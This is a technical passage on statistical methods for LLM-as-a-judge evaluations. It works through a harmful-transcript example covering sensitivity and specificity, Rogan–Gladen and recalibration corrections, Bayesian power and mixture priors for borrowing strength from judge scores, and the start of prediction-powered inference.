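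The sensitivity estimate is based on only 20 harmful transcripts, so the judge's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Narrowing that interval to about 10 points either way would take about 62 harmful transcripts. If 10% of transcripts are harmful, the experts would have to read about 620 random ones to find that many, at a cost of $12,400. The judge also missed an estimated 41 harmful transcripts, or 2.4% of the 1,754 it left unflagged, but the interval for that number runs from about 16 to 103.

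### From flags to a rate of harm

There are two common ways to use these numbers to estimate the share of all 2,000 transcripts that experts would call harmful.

The Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening, works backwards from the judge's error rates. The judge's flags consist of harmful transcripts that it catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

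Solving for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge flagged 246 of the 2,000 transcripts, or 12.3%, so the estimate is (0.123 + 0.922 − 1) / 0.722, or 6.3%.

Recalibration by flag assigns each flagged transcript the share of flagged transcripts that experts called harmful, and each unflagged transcript the same share among unflagged ones. The estimated harm rate is the average of these values over all transcripts, 0.123 × 53.3% + 0.877 × 2.4%, or 8.6%.

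Both methods give the experts' 10% when applied to the 15% flag rate in the shared sample, but they adjust differently for the overall flag rate, which is 2.7 points lower. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides this difference by J, which implies that harm is 3.7 points lower. Recalibration multiplies it by 0.51, the difference between 53.3% and 2.4%, which implies that harm is only 1.4 points lower. The ratio of the second adjustment to the first always equals the squared correlation, here 0.37, so the methods differ most when the judge is poor.

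The two methods also require different things to stay the same when the team moves to another system. Rogan–Gladen requires stable sensitivity and specificity. Recalibration requires the shares of flagged and unflagged transcripts that are harmful to stay stable, and those shares change with the rate of harm even if the judge works exactly as before. If only 1% of a new system's transcripts were harmful, the judge would flag 8.5% of them all, nearly all by mistake. Rogan–Gladen would recover the correct 1%, but the old recalibration would give 6.7%.

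Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason. In their simulations, it remained unbiased when the paired cases and the new cases had different rates of correct answers, while the alternatives did not. The simulations kept the judge's error rates constant, and a team has to check whether that holds for each new system. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on the same assumption when it used the formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper also applied the correction to comparisons between human reviewers, although none of the labelled pairs came from such comparisons, and it calls the assumption plausible but untested.

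When the paired cases are a random sample from the same system, as in the worked example, both sets of rates apply and the choice between methods depends on precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that no standard method is more precise in large samples than recalibration by flag. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which the section on correcting the proxy explains, matches it. Rogan–Gladen was the least precise of the corrections they compared. With the example's rates, their formulas give a standard error of 1.7 points for recalibration and 3.0 for Rogan–Gladen. Using only the experts' 200 verdicts gives 2.1, so for this system the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge.

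Chen and colleagues found a larger gap on real votes from Arena. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, and corrected two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with a random tenth of the votes. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the efficient methods and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so a low J magnifies sampling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports the same problem on biology questions, where one judge's J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3.

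Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat an estimate from the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

An interval for a Rogan–Gladen estimate has to include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. For the 1,800 transcripts that only the judge scored, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to about 12%. About 80% of the variance comes from specificity, even though the team knows it more precisely than sensitivity. Because most transcripts are harmless, an error of one percentage point in specificity changes the expected number of flags by nearly one per 100 transcripts, whereas the same error in sensitivity affects only the few harmful transcripts.

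*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles this with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew the 82 papers along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are not independent. A team whose transcripts come in groups, such as several attempts at one task, should resample whole groups for the same reason.

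### Recalibrating graded scores

Many judges give grades, such as 1 to 5, rather than flags. Recalibration then means estimating the average expert score for each grade. Averaging the expert scores within each grade separately works if every grade has enough cases, but some grades are usually rare.

Linear recalibration fits a straight line: expert score = α + β × judge score. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, for example, a judge score of 5 becomes 4 and a judge score of 2 becomes 2.2. This method needs few paired cases but can't fit a curved relationship between the two scores.

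Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher judge grade never goes with a lower average expert score. It starts from the average expert score for each grade and merges neighbouring averages that are in the wrong order, replacing them with their combined average. Suppose experts give average scores of 1.4, 2.6, 2.2, 3.5 and 4.1 to answers that the judge graded 1 to 5, with equally many answers at each grade. The averages for grades 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so both become 2.4 and the others stay the same. Merging leaves the overall average unchanged, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes.

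Recalibration forces the average error on the paired cases to zero, so an average error of zero doesn't show that it worked. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 scores from an expert panel to recalibrate three judges that were stricter than the panel. The average difference fell to zero, but the range of scores also narrowed, because recalibration raised every score and could not raise any above 5. This narrowing is common, since each recalibrated score is an average and averages vary less than individual scores. A team that counts how many answers score below 2 after recalibration will therefore tend to find too few.

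Isotonic recalibration can also fit noise. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that the isotonic curve memorised the paired data when combined judge scores took only a few distinct values. When labels are scarce, the paper recommends either a smoother curve with a penalty on extreme fits or Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. Teams can detect overfitting by splitting the paired cases into parts and recalibrating each part with a curve fitted to the others (cross-fitting).

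None of these methods makes the judge better at telling good answers from bad. Subasic and colleagues compared 17 methods, and 14 significantly improved on raw judge scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 both before and after. A curve that never decreases can't reverse the order of two answers, so changing the order takes extra information. *Causal Judge Evaluation* adds the length of each response to the recalibration, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality, and reports more accurate rankings as a result.

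The best overall method in the comparison by Subasic and colleagues was quantile matching, which replaces each of the judge's scores with the expert score at the same percentile. It reduced the median error from raw scores by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and reproduced the spread of human scores especially well. It is less suitable for building a prior because it doesn't account for how well the judge's scores predict the experts' scores. If the judge's scores were random but had the same distribution as the experts', quantile matching would leave them unchanged, whereas proper recalibration would give every answer the experts' average score.

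A few hundred paired cases are usually enough for simple methods. Subasic and colleagues found that when they stopped after 200 labels, a method's error was about 5% to 6% above its lowest error at any point, and when they stopped after 100, it was about 9% above. Fitting a method to ten times as many labels reduced its error by only 4.3%.

More flexible methods can benefit from more paired data. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight line with a neural network that can learn almost any smooth curve. With 100 paired scores, the two had similar errors on individual answers. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.32 points and the line's was 0.36. Morandi used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones and generated artificial judge scores with a built-in curve that no straight line could fit. The network was therefore certain to have lower error with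 enough data, and the experiment doesn't show how often real judges have errors of that shape.

### Estimating the judge's errors and the answer together

A team usually measures its judge first and then uses the result to study its AI systems. A Bayesian regression can do both at once, so that the conclusions about the systems reflect uncertainty about the judge. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for this in detail, and UK AISI's post on judges summarises it.

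Their main example has a researcher and a judge grade the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. Half of the answers come from one language model and half from another. The regression gives each score an underlying quality on a continuous scale:

quality = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

Here "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for the researcher, and "system" is coded the same way for the two models. The regression estimates nine cut-points that divide the scale into ten grades. The grades therefore don't have to be equally spaced, so moving from 8 to 9 can take more improvement than moving from 4 to 5.

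The difference between the judge and the researcher is 2β₁, in log-odds. If it is −0.7, the judge's odds of giving at least a 7 are half the researcher's, and the same ratio applies to any other grade threshold. Dubois and colleagues suggest treating the two graders as equivalent if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies between −0.18 and 0.18.

Adding a term for each combination of grader and system shows whether a judge is biased toward its own developer's model, and adding a term for length shows whether it is biased toward long answers. The examples use simulated data, so they show how the analysis works but not how large these biases are in real judges.

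A team with several rubrics and few labels for each can use a hierarchical model. Morandi fits a separate line for each rubric but assumes that the slopes and intercepts come from a common distribution. The line for a rubric with only five paired cases then stays close to the average of the others, and one based on hundreds of cases depends mostly on that rubric's own data. Morandi's experiment used only one rubric, so it didn't test how much the hierarchical model helps. Morandi also suggests investigating the judge's prompt when the slope is probably below 0.3. A low slope can also mean that the judge's scores vary more than the experts', so the team should check the correlation too.

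*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models comparisons between two answers, where a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. It estimates how much better one answer is, how likely a tie is, each person's typical mistakes, and each judge's preference for a position. Separating quality from position requires showing the judge each pair in both orders. Suppose that, ignoring ties, a judge picks answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when A comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, corresponds to a 71% preference for A with no position bias, and half their difference, 0.49, is the effect of position. With only one order, evaluators would see 80% or 60% and could not tell how much of it was due to position.

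People also need to be able to answer "tie". Without that option, an even split could mean either that the answers are equally good or that people hold strong and opposite views.

A team with no expert labels can also use a Bayesian model, but the results then depend heavily on its assumptions about the judge. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that yes-or-no scores rank systems correctly, given enough data, if the judge is better than chance and makes errors at the same rates on every system. With three or more grades, those conditions are not enough. For example, a judge might give a 3 to every answer that deserves a 2 and grade all other answers correctly. A system whose answers all deserve a 2 would then average 3. A system with 45% of its answers worth a 1 and 55% worth a 3 is slightly better, with a true average of 2.1, but the judge would score it far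 lower. Vossler and colleagues therefore put a prior on the judge's quality and vary that prior to see whether the ranking changes. The ranking held on some benchmarks, such as GPQA, but not on Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

### When experts disagree

The calculations so far treat the expert's verdict as correct, but experts make mistakes and disagree. For example, METR's maintainers disagreed about human changes that their projects had already accepted. When harm is rare, even a few expert mistakes can make a judge look much worse than it is.

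Suppose the judge were perfect and experts mislabelled a random 5% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. If experts called 10% of transcripts harmful, the true rate would be 5.6%, and almost half of the "harmful" verdicts would be mistakes. The perfect judge would agree with the experts 95% of the time but have a measured sensitivity of only 53%.

The effect of expert disagreement on the estimated harm rate depends on what the team wants to know. If it wants the share of transcripts that a typical expert would call harmful, random disagreement makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If it wants the share that is truly harmful, the experts' 10% is wrong, and correcting the judge to match the experts reproduces their error.

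Having a second expert read some of the same transcripts helps estimate how well any judge could predict a single expert's verdicts. If the two experts' verdicts correlate at 0.7 and their errors are independent, no judge's squared correlation with a single expert can exceed 0.7 over many transcripts. The judge's squared correlation of 0.37 with one expert would then correspond to about 0.53 with the average verdict of many experts.

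Some disagreement isn't error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lapses of attention from real differences in how people interpret a question. It also describes the effect of making people choose one answer when they find several reasonable. An expert and a judge may both think that "harmful" and "harmless" are defensible for a borderline transcript, but choose differently when they can give only one answer. The table then records a judge error even though the two agree.

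This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate whether comments were toxic. The usual method is to pick the model that agrees best with a single human label per comment. The model chosen that way performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. They recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option serves the same purpose, provided that raters are told to use it whenever both answers are defensible.

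In the worked example, a second expert could reread, for $1,360, the 34 transcripts that the judge flagged or the first expert called harmful, plus a random 34 of the other 166. The second expert should see neither earlier verdict, and each of the random 34 should count about five times in the results because it represents about five transcripts. The 14 apparent false alarms and 4 apparent misses are especially worth rereading because the first expert may have misjudged some of them.

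## Turning the proxy result into a prior and choosing its weight

A team that uses the judge's result as a prior has to decide how many expert verdicts that result is worth.

### Counting a proxy score as a fraction of a costly one

The simplest method is the power prior, which counts each proxy score as a fixed fraction, a, of a costly one. With a = 0 the team ignores the judge, and with a = 1 it treats every judge score as an expert verdict. (The name comes from the general form, which raises the likelihood of the proxy data to the power a.)

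In the worked example, the experts found 20 harmful transcripts and 180 harmless ones, and the judge flagged 216 of the other 1,800. Starting from a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the posterior is

Beta(1 + 20 + 216a, 1 + 180 + 1,584a)

Its mean is 10.4% for a = 0, 10.9% for a = 0.05 and 11.8% for a = 1. Giving the judge more weight moves the estimate further from the 8.6% that recalibration gave. The judge's flag rate was five points too high on the shared transcripts, so a flag rate of 12% on the rest suggests that well under 12% are harmful, but the power prior uses the 12% without correcting it. A smaller weight reduces the error but doesn't change its direction, so evaluators have to correct a biased proxy before weighting it.

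A fixed fraction also gives the proxy more influence as its scores accumulate. If the judge scored 18,000 transcripts and flagged 12% of them, a weight of 0.05 would make those scores count as much as 900 expert verdicts, and the estimate would rise to 11.7%. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a review of 218 ways to borrow data in medicine, warns that a large source can dominate even when it conflicts with the new data.

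The team can't fix the bias by setting the prior's mean to 8.6% and then updating on the 200 expert verdicts. The 8.6% already uses those verdicts, so this would count them twice. The correction has to come from other data, such as results from earlier systems.

### Learning the weight from past systems

Suppose the team has used the same judge and similar experts to evaluate several earlier systems. The judge's flag rate averaged 4 percentage points higher than the experts' rate, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2 points across systems. If the new system resembles the earlier ones, a flag rate of 12% suggests a harm rate of about 8%, give or take 2 points.

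To express this prior in expert reads, the team can find the beta distribution with the same mean and variance. A beta distribution with mean m and effective sample size N has variance m(1 − m) / (N + 1). Setting that equal to the square of the spread gives

N = m(1 − m) / spread² − 1 = 0.08 × 0.92 / 0.02² − 1 = 183

The prior therefore carries as much weight as 183 expert reads. It contributes 14.6 harmful transcripts and 168.4 harmless ones. Adding the experts' 20 harmful and 180 harmless transcripts gives a posterior mean of 34.6 / 383, or 9.0%. If the bias had varied by 5 points between systems, the prior would carry the weight of only 28 reads, and the posterior mean would be 9.8%.

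These figures treat the judge's 12% as exact. It is an average over n transcripts, so it has a sampling variance of its own, which adds to the uncertainty about the bias:

N = m(1 − m) / (spread² + Var(G) / n) − 1

| Judge scores (n) | Prior's worth in expert reads, spread of 2 points | Prior's worth in expert reads, spread of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 78 | 23 |
| 1,800 | 159 | 28 |
| 18,000 | 180 | 28 |
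| No limit | 183 | 28 |

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as n grows, so the spread in the judge's bias limits how many expert reads the prior can be worth, however many judge scores the team collects. With a spread of 2 points, going from 1,800 judge scores to 18,000 would cost $810 and add the equivalent of 21 expert reads, which the team could buy for $420. With a spread of 1 point, the limit would be 735 reads.

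*The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that look up documents before they answer, reports a similar limit in practice. The researchers added annotations from a GPT-4o-mini judge to 200 human-labelled cases. The judge had a high false-positive rate, and they concluded that even large numbers of its labels could not replace a modest amount of human annotation.

The spread also determines the right weight for a power prior. For normally distributed data and a single source, Wang and colleagues give an exact conversion. If σ is the standard error of the source's average and d is the standard deviation of the difference between source and target, it amounts to

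a = σ² / (σ² + d²)

With 1,800 judge scores, σ is 0.77 points, so a spread of 2 points gives each score a weight of 0.13. With 18,000 scores, the weight per score is 0.014. This weight falls almost as fast as the number of scores rises, so the total weight hardly grows.

Subtracting an average bias works badly when harm is rare. If the judge had flagged 3% of transcripts, subtracting 4 points would give a negative harm rate. Measuring the bias in log-odds avoids this, and it also allows for the fact that biases tend to be smaller, in percentage points, when rates are low.

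### When there are only a few past systems

The bias measured on each past system is an estimate. In the worked example, the judge's five-point bias has a standard error of 2.1 points because it comes from 200 shared transcripts. If the team had measured past systems on samples like this, the measured biases would vary by about 2 points even if the judge's true bias were the same on all of them, and a true spread of 2 points would appear as 2.9 points.

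A hierarchical model separates the two sources of variation. It assumes that the true biases come from a common distribution with spread ν, and that the estimate for past system h has a standard error s. Each system gets the weight w = 1 / (s² + ν²). The prior for the new system's bias is then centred on the weighted average, with variance

1 / Σw + ν²

where Σw is the sum of the weights. Medical statisticians call the result a meta-analytic-predictive prior. With five past systems, each measured on 200 transcripts, and a true spread of 2 points, the standard deviation of this prior is 2.4 points. Its ceiling is 129 expert reads, compared with 183 if the average bias were known exactly.

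Not knowing the spread matters more. Suppose the team had measured the biases of five systems without error and found a standard deviation of 2 points. If biases are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true spread would run from 1.2 to 5.7 points. The prior could then be worth between about 21 and about 510 expert reads.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they estimate how much results vary between studies. *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) repeated its estimates with only 5, 10, 20 or 40 of the available meta-analyses. The smaller sets gave more variable results and could suggest more heterogeneity, because they contained too little evidence to rule out large values. A team with five past systems can therefore expect a wide prior, which doesn't prove that the judge is erratic.

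With fewer than three studies, the data contain almost no information about the spread, and *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study* (2025) notes that it has to be assumed. A common choice is a half-normal distribution, which favours small spreads but allows larger ones. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) uses one with a scale of 0.5 for effects measured on a logarithmic scale. For log-odds at a harm rate of 8%, this gives a median spread of about 2.5 percentage points and a 95th percentile of about 7. In one of that paper's examples, the data barely changed the distribution for the spread. A team with so few studies should say that it assumed the spread, since the weight on its judge depends directly on it.

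### Priors that give way when the experts disagree

A prior learned from past systems can still be badly wrong about a new one. The beta prior equivalent to 183 reads keeps its full weight whatever the experts find. If they called 60 of the 200 transcripts harmful, or 30%, the posterior mean would be 19.5%, which neither the prior nor the experts' labels support.

A robust mixture prior guards against this by adding a vague component. For example, the team might give 50% probability to the prior based on past systems and 50% to a flat prior. The team then uses Bayes' theorem to update both the harm rate estimate and these probabilities, which shift toward the prior that better predicted the experts' results.

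| Experts' result | Flat prior only | Past-systems prior only | Half-and-half mixture | Final probability of the past-systems part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 harmful (10%) | 10.4% | 9.0% | 9.2% | 91% |
| 30 of 200 harmful (15%) | 15.3% | 11.7% | 13.6% | 47% |
| 60 of 200 harmful (30%) | 30.2% | 19.5% | 30.2% | Below 0.001% |

The mixture has little downside when the sources agree, and it ignores the judge's results almost completely when they clearly conflict. It is least helpful in between, as at 15%, where the estimate depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Experts also need to read enough transcripts to reveal a conflict. If they had read only ten and found three harmful, the past-systems part of the mixture would still have a probability of 29%.

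Mixtures have no single agreed effective sample size. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), a guide to the software package RBesT, compares several definitions. One matches a single beta distribution to the mixture's mean and variance, and tends to give very low figures. It gives 1.4 expert reads for the half-and-half mixture, although that mixture shifts the estimate by more than a percentage point when the experts find 10%. Another, the Morita method, tends to give high figures.

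*Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) proposes a test for definitions of a prior's effective sample size. If a prior is worth N reads and the team expects to add 100 more, the posterior should be worth N + 100 on average. Earlier definitions fail this test for some priors, and the paper introduces one that passes. Individual results can still vary a lot around the average because, according to *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies*, the posterior contains less information when the prior and data conflict. The team should therefore report the two parts of a mixture and their probabilities alongside any single figure.

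Commensurate priors model the difference between source and target directly. *Combining Nonexchangeable Functional or Survival Data Sources in Oncology* (Murray, Hobbs and Carlin, 2015) uses a version with two parts, both centred on the source's value. The narrow part (the spike) keeps the target practically equal to the source, while the wide part (the slab) lets it be far away. For the judge, the spike would mean that the new system has the usual four-point bias, and the slab would allow almost any bias.

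The results can be sensitive to the probability of the spike. If that probability is too low, the model borrows little even from a source that matches perfectly. If it is too high, the source's bias carries over into the estimate. Murray and colleagues recommend simulating a range of likely differences at the planned sample size and choosing a probability that keeps the errors acceptable. The width of the slab matters less, unless it is so narrow that the model keeps borrowing from a source whose results differ.

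### Weights estimated from the conflict

Another approach sets the weight of a power prior from the observed difference between the two sources. The empirical Bayes version chooses the weight that makes the data most probable. For normally distributed data, Wang and Tiwari (2024), in *A Bayesian Bootstrap Approach for Dynamic Borrowing for Minimizing Mean Squared Error*, give it as

a = σ₁² / (max(D², σ₁² + σ₀²) − σ₀²)

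where D is the observed difference, σ₁ is the standard error of the source and σ₀ is that of the target. The weight is 1 whenever the difference is no larger than its own standard error. Wang and Tiwari criticise this feature because it can mean full borrowing from a source that is moderately different.

This can go badly, as the worked example shows. The judge's 12% and the experts' 10% differ by 2 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the judge's raw figure gets a weight of 1 and the estimate is 11.8%. The corrected figure of 8% is also 2 points from the experts' 10%, so it would also get a weight of 1. The biased figure can be distinguished from the corrected one by using the shared transcripts, but not by comparing the two averages.

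Wang and Tiwari derive a more cautious rule by minimising the expected squared error. If δ is the true difference, the best weight on the source's average, relative to a weight of 1 on the target's, is

σ₀² / (σ₁² + δ²)

They replace δ with the observed difference, which never leads to more borrowing than the empirical Bayes rule. In the example, the relative weight is 0.98 and the estimate is 11.0%, which is still in the wrong direction, but by less. In their simulations, this rule had lower error than empirical Bayes except when the two sources were very similar. They also recommend capping the amount of borrowing under any rule.

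All of these rules protect better against large proxy errors than small ones. If experts found 30% harmful and the prior was centred on 8%, the empirical Bayes weight would fall below 0.01. A proxy that is wrong by several standard errors therefore has little effect on the estimate, but one that is wrong by about one standard error can get full weight.

Test-then-pool is a cruder version of the same idea. The team tests whether the proxy and costly results differ significantly, pools them if they don't, and otherwise discards the proxy data. The difference between 12% and 10% is far from significant, so this method also gives 11.8%.

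*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* tested most of these methods in simulations based on six medical case studies, such as using an adult trial of a drug to help analyse a trial in children. Borrowing reduced the average error when the effects in the two groups agreed. As the effects diverged, this benefit disappeared and the intervals could miss the true value far too often. Commensurate priors with well-chosen settings best balanced the benefit against this risk. Test-then-pool often did poorly, and no method was best on every measure. At the same false positive rate, a power prior with a fixed weight was competitive on estimation error. Adapting the weight to the data is therefore not always worth the added complexity, particularly if past systems already provide a reasonable weight.

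### Why a learned weight never reaches full trust

A Bayesian might prefer to treat the weight as unknown, give it a beta prior between 0 and 1, and update it with the data. Intuitively, the posterior for the weight should approach 0 when the proxy and costly evaluations conflict and 1 when they agree.

*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for normal data, a normalized power prior discounts the earlier data even when the two sources agree exactly. The same is true, to a close approximation, for yes-or-no data. If the weight starts with a Beta(p, q) prior and the two sources give exactly the same estimate, the posterior for the weight approaches Beta(p + ½, q) as the new sample grows without limit. Starting from a uniform prior, the average weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

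For example, in two trials of the antibiotic fidaxomicin, 71.5% and 70.9% of patients had the outcome of interest. Although these results were nearly identical, the posterior for the weight was almost as flat as the prior.

This is because two datasets provide only one comparison. However large the datasets are, one close match doesn't show how much such sources usually differ, just as data from one past system reveals almost nothing about how much a judge's bias varies between systems.

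Conflict has a stronger effect, though it can be slow. When the two samples differ by three of the source's standard errors, the posterior for the weight has only a slight peak, near 0.1, even with unlimited new data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) proves that the weight goes to 0 if both samples grow and any fixed difference remains. It also extends both results to generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Since almost every judge has some bias, a very large evaluation with a learned weight would give the judge almost no influence. This does little harm, because the experts' verdicts would then be enough on their own.

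The limitation matters more in small evaluations, where the team needs the prior most and the learned weight stays close to its starting distribution. Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing the weight from outside knowledge, giving it a prior that favours high values, or estimating it by empirical Bayes, which does allow full pooling.

Shen and colleagues instead design the beta prior before seeing the data. The team imagines two results, one in which the sources agree perfectly and one in which they differ by the most it would tolerate. It chooses p and q to make the weight as high as possible in the first case and as low as possible in the second. For the judge, the team could base the tolerable difference on the spread across past systems.

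### Priors centred on AI predictions

The methods so far produce a prior for a single rate. A team may instead want to estimate a median or the weights of a classifier, where a beta prior doesn't apply. O'Hagan and Ročková (2025), in *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference*, use an AI model's predictions to build a prior for the whole distribution of the data.

The method uses a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over distributions. Its centre here is the distribution of cases as labelled by the AI model, and its concentration α acts as the effective sample size. For yes-or-no scores it reduces to a beta prior, so the prior worth 183 reads is a Dirichlet process centred on a rate of 8% with α = 183.

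The calculation repeats three steps many times:

1. Take the n cases with real labels and a large number of cases with AI labels.
2. Give every case a random weight, so that the real labels have a share of about n / (n + α) of the total and the AI labels have the rest.
3. Compute the quantity of interest from the weighted cases.

Together, the results approximate the posterior. The number of AI-labelled cases affects only how smooth the approximation is, because α limits their total weight.

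In one experiment, O'Hagan and Ročková trained a small neural network on 58 labelled patients to tell six skin diseases apart by their symptoms. The prior used labels from GPT-4o, which was right only about 60% of the time. With α = 1, even this poor proxy raised the network's accuracy by 5%. Above α = 10, where the prior had more than about a sixth of the weight of the real data, the network was less accurate than one trained on the real patients alone.

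They also propose choosing the largest α for which the posterior intervals still cover the true value as often as they should. Since the true value is unknown, in practice they repeatedly resample the labelled data and check the intervals against the sample instead. They tested this by estimating the share of galaxies with spiral arms from 1,000 images labelled by people and about 15,000 labelled by a vision model. They took the true value from the full set of human labels.

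The 90% intervals remained accurate up to an α of about 200. The resampling method chose 783, and matching the intervals' width to that of prediction-powered inference intervals gave 753, both nearly four times that limit. Width matching can't detect a prior centred in the wrong place, and the resampling method depends on a labelled sample that has its own error. Tuning on the labelled data therefore isn't a reliable way to determine how much bias in a prior is acceptable.

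### Correcting the AI prior before weighting it

In 2026, Choi and O'Hagan (2026), in *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors*, added a correction step, which they call rectification. It uses labelled cases to adjust the AI predictions before they become the centre of the prior. They also derived a formula for how far an imperfect prior moves the result in large samples:

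bias ≈ γ / (1 + γ) × J⁻¹ × score discrepancy

Here γ is α / n, the weight of the prior relative to the labelled data. The score discrepancy measures how far the prior's data are from satisfying the equation that defines the right answer, and J converts that gap into the units of the answer. For an average, J is 1 and the discrepancy is the AI average minus the true one. A judge that scores five points too high on average would bias the result by 2.5 points at γ = 1 and by about 4.5 points at γ = 10. The formula also shows that the corrected predictions only have to be right about the features that affect the answer.

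For a single numerical outcome, Choi and O'Hagan recommend quantile mapping, the method that did best in the comparison by Subasic and colleagues. They tested it at γ = 1 on two problems where a much larger dataset provided the right answer. For the lower quartile of gene activity in yeast, the estimate from uncorrected predictions was off by 1.4 units, more than ten times the width of the 90% interval, and the interval never contained the true value in 100 repetitions. Correction reduced the average error to 0.008 and raised coverage to 90%. For the relationship between age and income in US census data, correction reduced the average error from about $180 per year of age to about $7 and raised coverage from 6% to 89%.

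These results show that correction prevents serious damage, but they are weaker evidence that the AI predictions help. For age and income, the corrected prior did about as well as the labelled data alone on the interval score, which rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses.

The gain was clearer in classification, where Choi and O'Hagan repeated the skin-disease experiment with GPT-5.5 and a correction suited to class probabilities. The uncorrected prior improved accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and only within a narrow range of weights. The corrected prior improved it by up to 4.9 points and helped at every weight they tried, from γ = 0.01 to 64, so the choice of weight mattered much less.

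Using the same labelled cases to correct the prior and then to update it counts them twice. Choi and O'Hagan reduce this problem by refitting the correction on a new random resample in every round, so that the posterior reflects the correction's uncertainty. In the gene experiment, refitting in every round instead of fitting once raised coverage from 62% to 85% for a simpler correction that shifted all predictions by a constant.

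Because quantile mapping doesn't make individual predictions more informative, a good match after correction is no reason to raise α.

### Reporting how much the answer depends on the weight

If readers trust the judge less than the team does, they need to know what they would have concluded. The simplest way to show them is to report the result for several priors, always including one that ignores the proxy. Suppose the team's rule is to investigate further if there is more than a 10% chance that over 12% of transcripts are harmful.

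| Prior | Worth in expert reads | Estimated harm rate | 95% interval | Chance that the rate exceeds 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 | 10.4% | 7% to 15% | 22% |
| Past systems, spread of 5 points | 28 | 9.8% | 6% to 14% | 13% |
| Past systems, spread of 2 points | 183 | 9.0% | 6% to 12% | 3% |
| Raw judge at full weight | 1,802 | 11.8% | 10% to 13% | 40% |

The estimates based on past systems differ by less than a point, but they lead to different decisions. The team would not investigate with a spread of 2 points but would with a spread of 5, and the decision changes between 3.5 and 4 points. Reporting this threshold lets readers ask whether the judge's bias could plausibly vary that much, which is easier to assess than whether 183 is the right effective sample size. With only five past systems, a spread of 4 points would be well within the uncertainty, so the team should investigate.

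The team should also vary the average bias estimated from past systems. A correction of 3 points instead of 4 would raise the estimate from 9.0% to 9.5%, and a correction of 5 points would lower it to 8.7%. Leaving out one past system at a time would show whether a single unusual system determines the correction.

It also helps to report how surprising the experts' result was under the prior. The prior worth 183 reads predicts about 16 harmful transcripts in a sample of 200, give or take 5.5, so the observed 20 is unsurprising. But 20 is also unsurprising under the raw judge's rate of 12%, which predicts 24, give or take 5. The check can therefore reveal a bad prior, but passing it doesn't show that a prior is good.

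Finally, the team should choose its main prior, and the rule for abandoning it, before the experts' results arrive. Otherwise, in this example, someone could look at the results and then pick a spread that avoided the investigation.

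## Correcting the proxy so that its errors do not bias the result

A prior learned from past systems corrects the judge's scores for its usual bias. When experts have read some of the new system's transcripts, the team can instead measure the judge's bias on that system and remove it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this while keeping the estimate unbiased, however bad the judge is.

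### Subtracting the measured bias

The average of H equals the average of G plus the average of H − G. PPI estimates these two parts from different cases. The average of G needs only the judge, so it comes from the many unpaired cases. The average of H − G needs both scores, so it comes from the paired ones:

estimate = average of G on unpaired cases + average of (H − G) on paired cases

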